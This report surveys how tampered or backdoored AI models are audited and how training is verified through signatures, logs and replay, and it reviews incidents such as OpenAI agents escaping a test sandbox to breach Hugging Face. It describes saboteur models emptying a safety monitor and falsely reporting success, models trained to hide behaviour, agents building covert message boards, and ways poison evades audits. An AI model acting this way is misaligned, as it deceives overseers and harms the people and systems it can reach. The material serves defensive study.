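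How Sheshadri and colleagues trained a target model mattered as much as the auditor's tools. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Stronger training not to confess made both kinds harder to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse.

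These success rates cover only models with a planted behaviour. An agent that must always give ten guesses would also give ten for a clean model, and the benchmark does not measure how convincing those would be. A developer using the audit as a release gate would need to know this, because they have to decide whether anything is wrong before working out what it is.

### An audit of overt saboteurs

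Anthropic has tested a version of the audit it runs before releasing its models. The company uses existing Claude models to help build new ones, so a model that acted against the company could tamper with its successor. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work they did for Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. The saboteurs were overt, meaning nobody had trained them to hide what they did. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was working again.

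The audit began with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), in which AI agents test a model in many invented scenarios. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. He classified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model a less than 50% chance.

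Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and Petri had nearly always marked them correctly. This evidence was hard to see in the combined results from thousands of transcripts, because the benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

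Treutlein and colleagues point out that comparing the models' automated scores with those of the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less, would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the two benign models also scored worse than the released one, so the same comparison could have made them look suspicious too.

Five models are too few to estimate error rates. The audit detected all three models with planted behaviour and accused neither of the other two. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and the second with a false positive rate as high as 78%. The transcripts are better evidence than the score because they contain acts of sabotage that anyone can read. The audit found such acts even in models that committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of tests on customers' coding tasks.

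Sabotage that looks like honest error would leave no such transcript. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare a model's average performance on different kinds of work, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. The coding assistant that inserts flaws for one contractor is closer to this kind of sabotage than to the overt kind.

### Looking for a loyalty without knowing whom it serves

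Lamerton and Roger made three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, loyal to one politician. Their audits of these models show how much the result depends on what the auditor already knows. They also audited a less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and three more models that they had trained on data in which the poison was diluted to between 3% and 12.5%.

They used five scripted techniques. The auditor asked about the loyalty directly, began the model's answer for it, began a private scratchpad for it, gave it raw text to continue, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique used ten prompts with three answers to each, making 150 answers for every model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table gives the share of these answers that revealed the loyalty:

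| What the auditor knew | Four main models | Three models with diluted poison | Unaltered models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activating condition as well | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 3–6% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Both the politician and the condition | 5–17% | 1–4% | 0% |

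The zeros for the main models are based on 1,800 answers. The 3–6% in the fourth row is an average across all five techniques, so it is lower than the 7–17% for direct questioning alone.

Strict scoring may explain part of this. A language model first checked the answers, instructed to count an admission only if it named the politician, the users who would activate the loyalty and the encouragement those users would receive. Lamerton and Roger then reviewed the 106 answers it had flagged and rejected 35. Some strictness is necessary, because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. But a real auditor might follow up a partial answer that this test counted as a failure. The prompts were also few and written in advance, unlike the varied batches that worked best in AuditBench.

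Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits of each model at each level of knowledge with Petri, which can adapt its questions as it goes. At the first four levels, Petri's scores did not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. At the last level, Petri played angry supporters of the politician who were ready to take extreme action. Lamerton and Roger read these transcripts by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest altered models and 50% of audits of the middle one.

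The unaltered version of the smallest model looked loyal in 70% of its audits, more often than the altered version did. It gave loyal-looking answers to extreme requests. An auditor who strongly suspected tampering and had no control for comparison would have wrongly concluded that the unaltered model had been tampered with.

Changing the politician gives a better control. In a scripted test of the middle model with full information, answers revealed the loyalty 18% of the time for the right politician and 4–8% for four others. With 50 answers for each name, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. Three of Petri's four scoring scales also separated the right politician from the rest.

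An auditor could in principle repeat this test for every plausible beneficiary and condition. Testing 100 beneficiaries under ten conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 20,000 audits, about ten times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's saboteur audit. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search too expensive, but a large developer could probably afford this one. The search would still fail if the list left out the real beneficiary or described the condition too loosely.

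Whether the models with diluted poison displayed the loyalty depended strongly on the form of the conversation. They displayed it in 56% to 65% of the test conversations designed to activate it. Yet even when Petri had the politician's name and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in only 3 of 20 audits of one model and in no audits of the other two.

### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data, using a monitor given no information about the loyalty. They took 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each was as training data.

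| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The share of alarms that were correct fell from 71% to 33% as the poison became rarer. Both percentages are very uncertain because there were so few alarms. The 33% is one correct alarm out of three, which is compatible with a true share from 6% to 79%. Every sample had two false alarms, so the share may have fallen only because there was less poison to find.

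Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small dataset, but if the monitor kept flagging about 2% of clean conversations, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms in a set of a million.

The poison was also easy to recognise, because it consisted of conversations in which an assistant encouraged violence or sabotage. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless, as Draganov and colleagues had already done to get past their data filters. A developer who kept the data and read a sample would have been more likely to detect an attack like Lamerton and Roger's than an auditor who received only the finished model.

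### How planted models differ from real ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour for an audit by briefly training the model further on one theme. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed more gradually. Planting can also leave accidental traces. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in one kind of training data caused some models to invent the user's reply after finishing an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this fault in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the fault, auditors could have learned to recognise it instead of the planted behaviour.

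Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than real ones. In a summary of the AuditBench work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it in about 51% of tests before they were trained not to confess. A real attacker may skip this training or do it badly. Lamerton and Roger deliberately planted a narrow loyalty, and a model that tried to help its beneficiary in every conversation would give auditors many more chances to notice.

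Auditors in these games also know that the model they are examining probably has a planted behaviour, so they keep looking when the first hour turns up nothing, and they take an odd transcript seriously. Bowman found a few warning signs in the benign models too, including a false report that one of them made while acting as a monitor. Such a report is good grounds for suspicion in a game where most of the models are saboteurs, but before an ordinary release, when tampering is unlikely, an auditor might reasonably put it down to a mistake.

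None of these audits tested a model that could reliably recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. Treutlein and colleagues list this behaviour among the ways a real saboteur might escape detection, along with sabotaging only when it is certain the work is real.

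## Checking the training process through records, signatures and replay

Training records may contain evidence of tampering that tests of the finished model miss. These records matter most for algorithm poisoning, which can plant a backdoor without changing any of the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) by altering only the code that calculates the loss. One of their backdoors made a face-counting model covertly recognise particular people. Another made a model rate every review containing a certain name as positive.

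Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. Somebody who got the altered code into a shared software library could therefore affect every developer who trained with it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes code poisoning as the kind of backdoor attack with the most potential victims. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also got their backdoors past existing defences. They say that people can find the altered code by inspecting the source, but the review warns that auditing loss code is hard in practice.

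An attacker could also leave both the data and the loss code alone and change something else:

- The random seed or the data order. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors needed only doctored random numbers, and an attacker who chooses the order of clean examples can influence where training moves the weights.
- The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean.
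- The quantiser, the tool that compresses the weights before release. It changes nearly every weight, so tests of the uncompressed model may not apply to the released one.
- The chat template, which wraps each message in extra text before the model receives it. Like a malicious system prompt, a doctored template could add a trigger to every conversation.

In all four cases, the hash of the dataset would stay the same.

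### A hash and a signature on a model file

Suppose a company releases a model with 8 billion parameters as a 16-gigabyte file. The hash function SHA-256 reduces the file to a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an intruder who can replace the file on the company's website can probably also replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because making one requires a private key, which the company can keep off the website.

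RSA, a common type of signature, works like this with very small numbers:

1. The company publishes the numbers 3233 and 17 as its public key and keeps the number 2753 private.
2. It hashes the model file. Suppose the result is 2790.
3. It calculates the signature, 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65, where "mod" means the remainder after division.
4. A user hashes the downloaded file, calculates 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790, and checks that the two numbers match.

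If someone has changed the file, the hash the user computes will no longer be 2790 and the check will fail. The intruder would need the private key to make a new signature for the changed file. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

A match proves that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the model was clean at that point. If an engineer had poisoned the loss code, the company would have signed a backdoored model, and every user's check would succeed. The signature also covers only the files the company included. If the company signed the weights but not the chat template, an intruder could replace the template and the check would still succeed.

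The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. It can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. A company that watches this log can notice signatures that someone else made in its name. In 2025, Nvidia announced that it was signing the models it publishes in its catalogue.

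An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, base models and software that went into a model. The two main formats for software inventories now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added AI and datasets in 2024. If a library turns out to contain poisoned code, a developer with these lists can quickly find every model trained with it. However, the lists contain only what somebody declared. An insider who trained on an extra dataset would leave it out, and a signature on the list would not reveal the omission.

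### Repeating part of the training

Somebody has to repeat some of the training to find out whether the declared data and code produced a model. Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that matching hashes show that nobody has altered the stored records, but only re-running the computation shows that the developer performed it honestly. Their system re-runs the computation inside a protected part of a processor, so the customer has to trust the hardware.

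Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out what the developer should log: the weights at regular checkpoints, the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and the training settings. An auditor can then check any interval:

1. Load the checkpoint from the start of the interval.
2. Train on the logged examples, in the same order and with the same settings.
3. Compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint in the log.

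Restarting training requires more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, an honest run may not repeat correctly.

Replay can show that the training log is accurate, but it can't show that the logged data and code are safe. If the log includes poisoned loss code, the auditor will run that code and reproduce the backdoor. Xia and colleagues likewise treat harmful data that the developer has declared as out of scope. Someone still has to review the data and code, and replay then shows whether the developer used what the reviewer saw.

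Even an honest replay usually ends with slightly different weights because computers round numbers differently, so the auditor has to allow some error. One measure divides the distance between the two final sets of weights by the average distance the weights moved during the interval. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes setting the limit above normal rounding noise but far below the distance between complete training runs. Xia and colleagues warn that an attacker could build up a harmful change from small shifts that each stay within the limit.

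### Tying the random seed to the data

A dishonest developer could also invent a log. It might start from weights close to the finished model, or construct examples that push the weights towards it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this by calculating the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes together, and r is a random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights.

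The auditor can then check that the model learned the examples in that order. At each checkpoint, Choi and colleagues subtract the model's loss on an example d from its average loss on examples held out of training. The difference is usually largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d. If the log contains made-up checkpoints, the pattern disappears. The new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the auditor samples 1% of the examples.

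These tests cannot find examples that the developer left out of the log, because the auditor does not know what to test for, but retraining the affected interval can reveal the omission. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and added 5% of undeclared computer code to one interval of 1,000 steps. The distance between checkpoints rose enough to look suspicious, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. But the added code came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the 420,000 tokens of poison in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance.

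### Checking one step at a time

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol designed to catch backdoors during training. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers. The auditor rejects the step if its version of those layers differs from the trainer's by more than a limit based on the variation between honest runs.

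This saves work because training calculates changes to the weights from the last layer backwards, so the auditor can stop early. For the fastest model, Falcon3-1B, checking a step took a third as long as training it. A much bigger saving is unlikely, because the auditor still has to run the batch forward through the whole model, which takes about a third of the computation in a training step.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned between 10% and 75% of a single batch. Their summary speaks of triggers in "up to 10%" of the training data, but 10% was the smallest share of poison in these tests. One attack made the models refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present:

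| Poisoned share of the batch | Refusals with the trigger | Refusals without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1–2.5% | 0.1–2.4% |
| 10% | 16–56% | 6–11% |
| 25% | 69–88% | 15–46% |

When the trainer claimed that the batch was clean, the auditor could detect poisoning at a 10% share by checking only the last layer in three of the four models. For Llama 3.2-1B, the auditor had to check more layers unless the poisoned share reached 50%. The protocol also caught trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps. Seddik and colleagues report how much the distances grew, but not the detection or false positive rates.

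These backdoors were crude, since models that refuse 15% of ordinary requests would probably fail a basic quality test. The batches were also small, at 16,384 tokens. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, at about 1,680 tokens, would make up 10% of such a batch, but only 0.04% of a batch of 4 million tokens. Nobody knows whether the method could detect such a small share in a larger model.

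The auditor cannot save much work by checking several steps together. The early layers change during real training but stay fixed in the auditor's copy, so the two versions diverge even if the trainer is honest. When Seddik and colleagues checked up to four steps at a time, detection got worse.

### Making two computers agree

If the trainer's and auditor's computers produced bit-for-bit identical results, the auditor would not need to allow for any error, and a single undeclared document would normally show up. Rounding makes this difficult. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, so the same training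 step can give different results on different machines.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences from an entire pre-training run in *OPEN-1B*. They work for Gensyn, whose software performs every sum in a fixed order on Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. The software also standardises rounding, the treatment of numbers very close to zero, and random number generation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, training code, checkpoints and a hash for every step. They had to restart training from earlier checkpoints several times because of technical problems, and used the hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart.

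The training ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software. Gensyn's library is proprietary, so an auditor has to trust it as well as the published training code. Donaghy and colleagues say their system can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data. This follows if the replay is exact, but they did not test it on a planted attack.

Exact replay adds less computing time if the auditor uses the same type of GPU and software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the necessary settings and records lengthened training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text. Nearly all of this increase came from making the GPU calculate in a fixed way, since hashing and recording added less than 1%.

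Other researchers are trying to make exact replay work across different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes exact replication on three types of Nvidia GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how Nvidia's GPUs round and add, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly. This method would not require the developer to slow down training, but a full training step also includes operations other than matrix multiplication.

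### How much of a run to replay

Replaying the whole of Gensyn's run would take one GPU of the same type more than three and a half years. An auditor would normally replay a random sample, and must not reveal the choice until the developer has committed to the log. Otherwise the developer could make only the chosen steps honest. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the probability of checking at least one false step is

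1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps finds a single false one 5% of the time. With ten false steps, the chance rises to 41%.

An attacker can exploit this by concentrating the poison. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides its run into about 810 intervals. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the run, they would fall in about 215 of these intervals. Replaying ten random intervals, or 1.2% of the run, would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the documents. If all 250 were in the same interval, the chance would be only 1.2%. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents into the data at random, so their main result does not show whether concentrated poison would work as well. Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps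 until they have covered the whole run.

An auditor could also check more of the steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues rank steps by sudden changes in loss and by how far the weights moved, then check more of the highest-ranked ones. In three runs, the top 15% of steps included 9 of 15 with a secretly altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the provider had skipped an update. In a second experiment, the ranking reduced auditing work by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. These comparisons set sample sizes using the locations of the attacks, which a real auditor would not know. A provider can also report false measurements to make a step look normal.

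Storage limits how often a developer can save checkpoints. Gensyn's training state takes 10 bytes for each parameter, 2 for the weight and 8 for two of the optimiser's running averages. One checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes, so saving one every 100 steps takes about 13 terabytes, and saving one at every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot at every step, possibly including the gradients and data, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. A single checkpoint of their hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters would need 50 terabytes. Saving occasional checkpoints and a hash of every step takes much less space, though Gensyn spent about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step on hashing.

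An outside auditor also needs to see the weights, data and code, which most companies keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, might eventually remove this need. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters in 41 to 59 seconds. But the proofs leave out the backward pass and the optimiser, the parts of training that change the weights. They show how a fixed model performs on text that the auditor chooses, so they cannot rule out algorithm poisoning.

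### Records that one insider cannot rewrite

Replay is only useful if the auditor gets the right records. A developer can link log entries by including the hash of each entry in the next one, so that changing one entry changes the hashes of all later entries. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage, which prevents changes to saved entries, and logs of every filter and transformation applied to the data. Along with the code history, such logs could help identify an insider like the intern ByteDance dismissed in 2024 for interfering with model training.

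Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve each change to datasets and filters and each release of a new model. This stops an employee from acting alone if the second approver reads the change and the employee cannot use the second approver's account. They also suggest dividing work on the filters between teams so that no single insider understands all of them, but note that this slows the work and may make the filters worse.

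A developer can check whether a filter still works by planting test samples in the incoming data. Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of one type of poison, and an insider replaces it with one that catches 90%. The developer secretly adds 100 samples of that poison and raises an alarm if the filter misses five or more. The working filter would cause a false alarm about 0.3% of the time, while the weakened one would trigger the alarm about 98% of the time. The developer must keep a list of the samples so that it can remove any that get through, but an insider who sees that list can build a filter that catches all 100 and lets the real poison pass.

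Each of these measures depends on trusting somebody:

| Measure | Who must be trusted | What that person could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Holders of the private key | Sign a poisoned model |
| Bill of materials | Whoever fills it in | Leave out a dataset or tool |
| Replay | The auditor, the author of the replay software, and reviewers of the declared data and code | Report a false match or approve a poisoned recipe |
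| Write-once log | Whoever writes the entries | Record false information from the start |
| Approval by several people | At least one of the required approvers | Conspire with the others or approve without looking |
| Planted test samples | Whoever chooses and hides them | Reveal them to the attacker |

An insider who controls the log could record a clean training run and then deploy a different model. Every replay would succeed, because the logged run really happened. To catch this, someone outside that insider's control has to hash the model on the servers and compare it with the final checkpoint. If the company compressed the model before release, the hashes will differ even without tampering. The checker then has to repeat the compression, preferably with a separately obtained copy of the quantiser, since a poisoned one would produce the same poisoned file twice.

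## Tampering observed in working pipelines

Few cases of tampering with working AI systems are public, and most accounts come from one of the parties involved. The clearest example of someone interfering with training code involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern, who worked on advertising technology, in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or large language models. It also said that social media posts about a disrupted cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

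A company insider dated the incident to the end of June, according to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. ByteDance wrote in a report of 5 November that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training, according to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The company therefore noticed within about two months, though none of these reports explains how. It confirmed the case publicly only after rumours had spread. Anonymous posts describe colleagues whose experiments kept failing for no apparent reason, which would be a natural first sign, but ByteDance has not confirmed these posts.

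ByteDance also sued the intern for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case that November. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) called it unusual for a company to sue an intern, and for so much money. The details of the code and the motive, reportedly anger over how the team shared its computing resources, remain allegations, since accepting a lawsuit is not the same as ruling on it. Chen also mentions a recording on an anonymous GitHub page in which the intern supposedly admits to uploading malicious code.

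The allegations describe sabotage, and none of these reports says that the intern planted hidden behaviour in a model.

### An altered prompt on a public chatbot

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users noticed within hours. xAI then said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

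The prompt is one of the settings that run a model, so changing it is algorithm poisoning, even though the weights stay the same. It is also the easiest kind to undo, because the company only has to restore the old text. Anyone could see the odd replies, but the explanation for them relies on xAI's own account. xAI did not publicly name the person who made the change or explain the motive.

A more careful attacker could have told Grok to raise the subject only with certain users, and those replies might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even then, xAI could have found the change by comparing the prompt in use with the approved one. An equivalent change to the weights would be much harder to interpret.

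### Did text in public repositories backdoor DeepSeek?

The best-known claim of data poisoning in a commercial language model concerns R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its safety rules when asked to research what Pliny, who is known for jailbreaking AI models, says about "liberating" them, and then to liberate itself. They attribute this to "Basilisk Venom", jailbreak text from Pliny's public code repository that they believe entered R1's training data. They cite as support a July 2024 prediction that poison in public data would take about six months to appear in a model's behaviour.

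Banerjee and Aarne repeat the claim as fact and use it to argue that such attacks are already happening. Their only source is the post, which Pliny co-wrote for 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models. The post's "confirmation" is a tweet by Figueroa, and it cites nothing from DeepSeek.

There are at least three other explanations for what they saw:

- **Live retrieval.** DeepSeek's chat service could search the web, and the request began with the word "Research". If search was on, R1 could have read Pliny's text during the conversation. The post says that live internet access played no part, but describes no test that rules it out.
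- **General knowledge.** R1 could have learned about Pliny from news and social media and imitated the style. The post itself says only that R1 must have been trained on the repository or "partially informed by" it.
- **Weak refusals.** The same request might have worked with any name in it. The post reports no success rate and no control.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test the first and third explanations. They would run the model without an internet connection, send it the request many times, and compare the results with those for an invented name. If Pliny's name worked much better than the invented one, R1 must have learned something about Pliny in training. The test would not show which text R1 learned it from. To find that out, DeepSeek would have to search its training data for the repository and, for firm evidence, retrain R1 without it.

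Even if R1 was trained on the repository, this may not have been data poisoning. People also publish jailbreaks for others to use, and the post does not show that anyone wrote these to influence a future model. The claim is plausible because some attacks need few documents, but it is weak evidence that anyone has backdoored a commercial model through public data.

### Malicious files and compromised software

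Many models that news stories call poisoned or backdoored are model files containing ordinary malware. In computer security, "backdoor" often means hidden remote access to a computer, so a story about backdoored models may have nothing to do with learned behaviour.

In *Data poisoning attacks*, Curry, an executive at a security company, describes roughly a hundred malicious models that the software company JFrog found by scanning files on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The danger he describes is malicious code in the files. He treats this as an example of data poisoning but gives no sign that an attacker had changed what the models learned. The code pointed to addresses on a South Korean research network, so researchers may have uploaded at least some of the files. Curry does not say how long the files had been online or whether they harmed anyone.

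A case from May 2026 looks similar. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises anyone who installed a package called "open-oss-privacy-filter" to delete the programs it left behind, check whether it changed their antivirus settings, and replace their passwords and keys. These are ordinary steps for removing Windows malware, and they don't require examining a model's behaviour.

Attackers have also reached the software that people use to train models. Between Christmas and New Year 2022, someone compromised the nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A nightly build is a test version produced automatically. People who used only the regular releases were safe. According to Sophos' *PyTorch*, the attackers obtained users' private SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

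An attacker who can run code on a training machine could alter the loss calculation, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in their experiments. Stealing keys is simpler and benefits the attacker sooner, although the keys might later give them access to a company's training cluster.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents escaped their isolated environment while trying to solve the test tasks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean.

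Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents had gained write access to source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected hashes. The agents could also read a database behind the dataset service, but had not written to it.

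According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company's agents uploaded their own malicious dataset and used public dataset repositories to store stolen data and pass commands. They also modified a private source-code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached a released product.

The two accounts agree if Hugging Face meant that nobody had altered the models and data other people use, and that no unauthorised code remained. Neither company reports a change to a hosted model's weights, but the agents did write to the site's dataset repositories.

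The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is much stronger than the evidence that the models are intact. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. The conclusion that the models and datasets are intact rests on Hugging Face's own review. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach calls such conclusions "bounded findings", because the attackers might have been able to change a package even though no unauthorised one shipped. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis, but it covered the agents' collaboration between 7 and 13 July.

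### Tampering inside OpenAI's test environment

The same agents also tampered with OpenAI's own systems. Beginning on 9 July, one of them attacked an internal store of container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It replaced the contents under a trusted image's name in an attempt to get its test target to run the altered version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any job had fetched or run the altered image.

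The agent made the substitution to complete its test task, not to plant behaviour in a model. But if the image had contained training software, the same substitution could have poisoned a training run. The change would have shown up in a log of the image's hash, but not in a log that listed only its name.

OpenAI's report also describes an unplanned influence on training. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, using it as a message board. OpenAI shut down that store on 5 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new board in another one. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board had been in training while the first was running. They may have learned the habit there, but the report does not demonstrate this. Nobody set out to poison the training, but the models had access to text that no developer had approved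 while they were being trained. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the breach and of models derived from it.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to a hacking test in which agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. An investigation connected the agents to Hugging Face only after another alert on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that this was about a week after the break-in.

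Hugging Face acted faster, cutting off the agents' network access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. It credits an AI system that sorts through security logs. But several of its tools had also raised alerts that nobody connected during the attack, according to noze. Experiments that measure detection rates treat an alert as a success, but at these companies an alert helped only when somebody understood it and acted.

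### How the cases came to light

| Case | First known sign | Time before someone noticed | Main source of confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance's training code | Not disclosed | Up to about two months | ByteDance |
| Grok's system prompt | Odd public replies | Hours | xAI, for the cause |
| Text said to have affected DeepSeek R1 | A request naming the repository's owner | About six months, if the claim is right | The two people making the claim |
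| Malicious files on Hugging Face | JFrog's file scan | Unknown | JFrog |
| OpenAI's package store | Alert about network scanning | One day to the alert, nine to recognising the compromise | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's servers | Security logs | About two days | Hugging Face and OpenAI |

Odd outputs exposed the Grok change quickly because they were frequent and public. Such outputs would be much less useful for detecting a coding assistant that inserts a flaw for one contractor, whose code few outsiders can read. Failed runs and crashes reveal tampering that disrupts other work, but an attacker planting a backdoor has a strong reason to avoid causing them.

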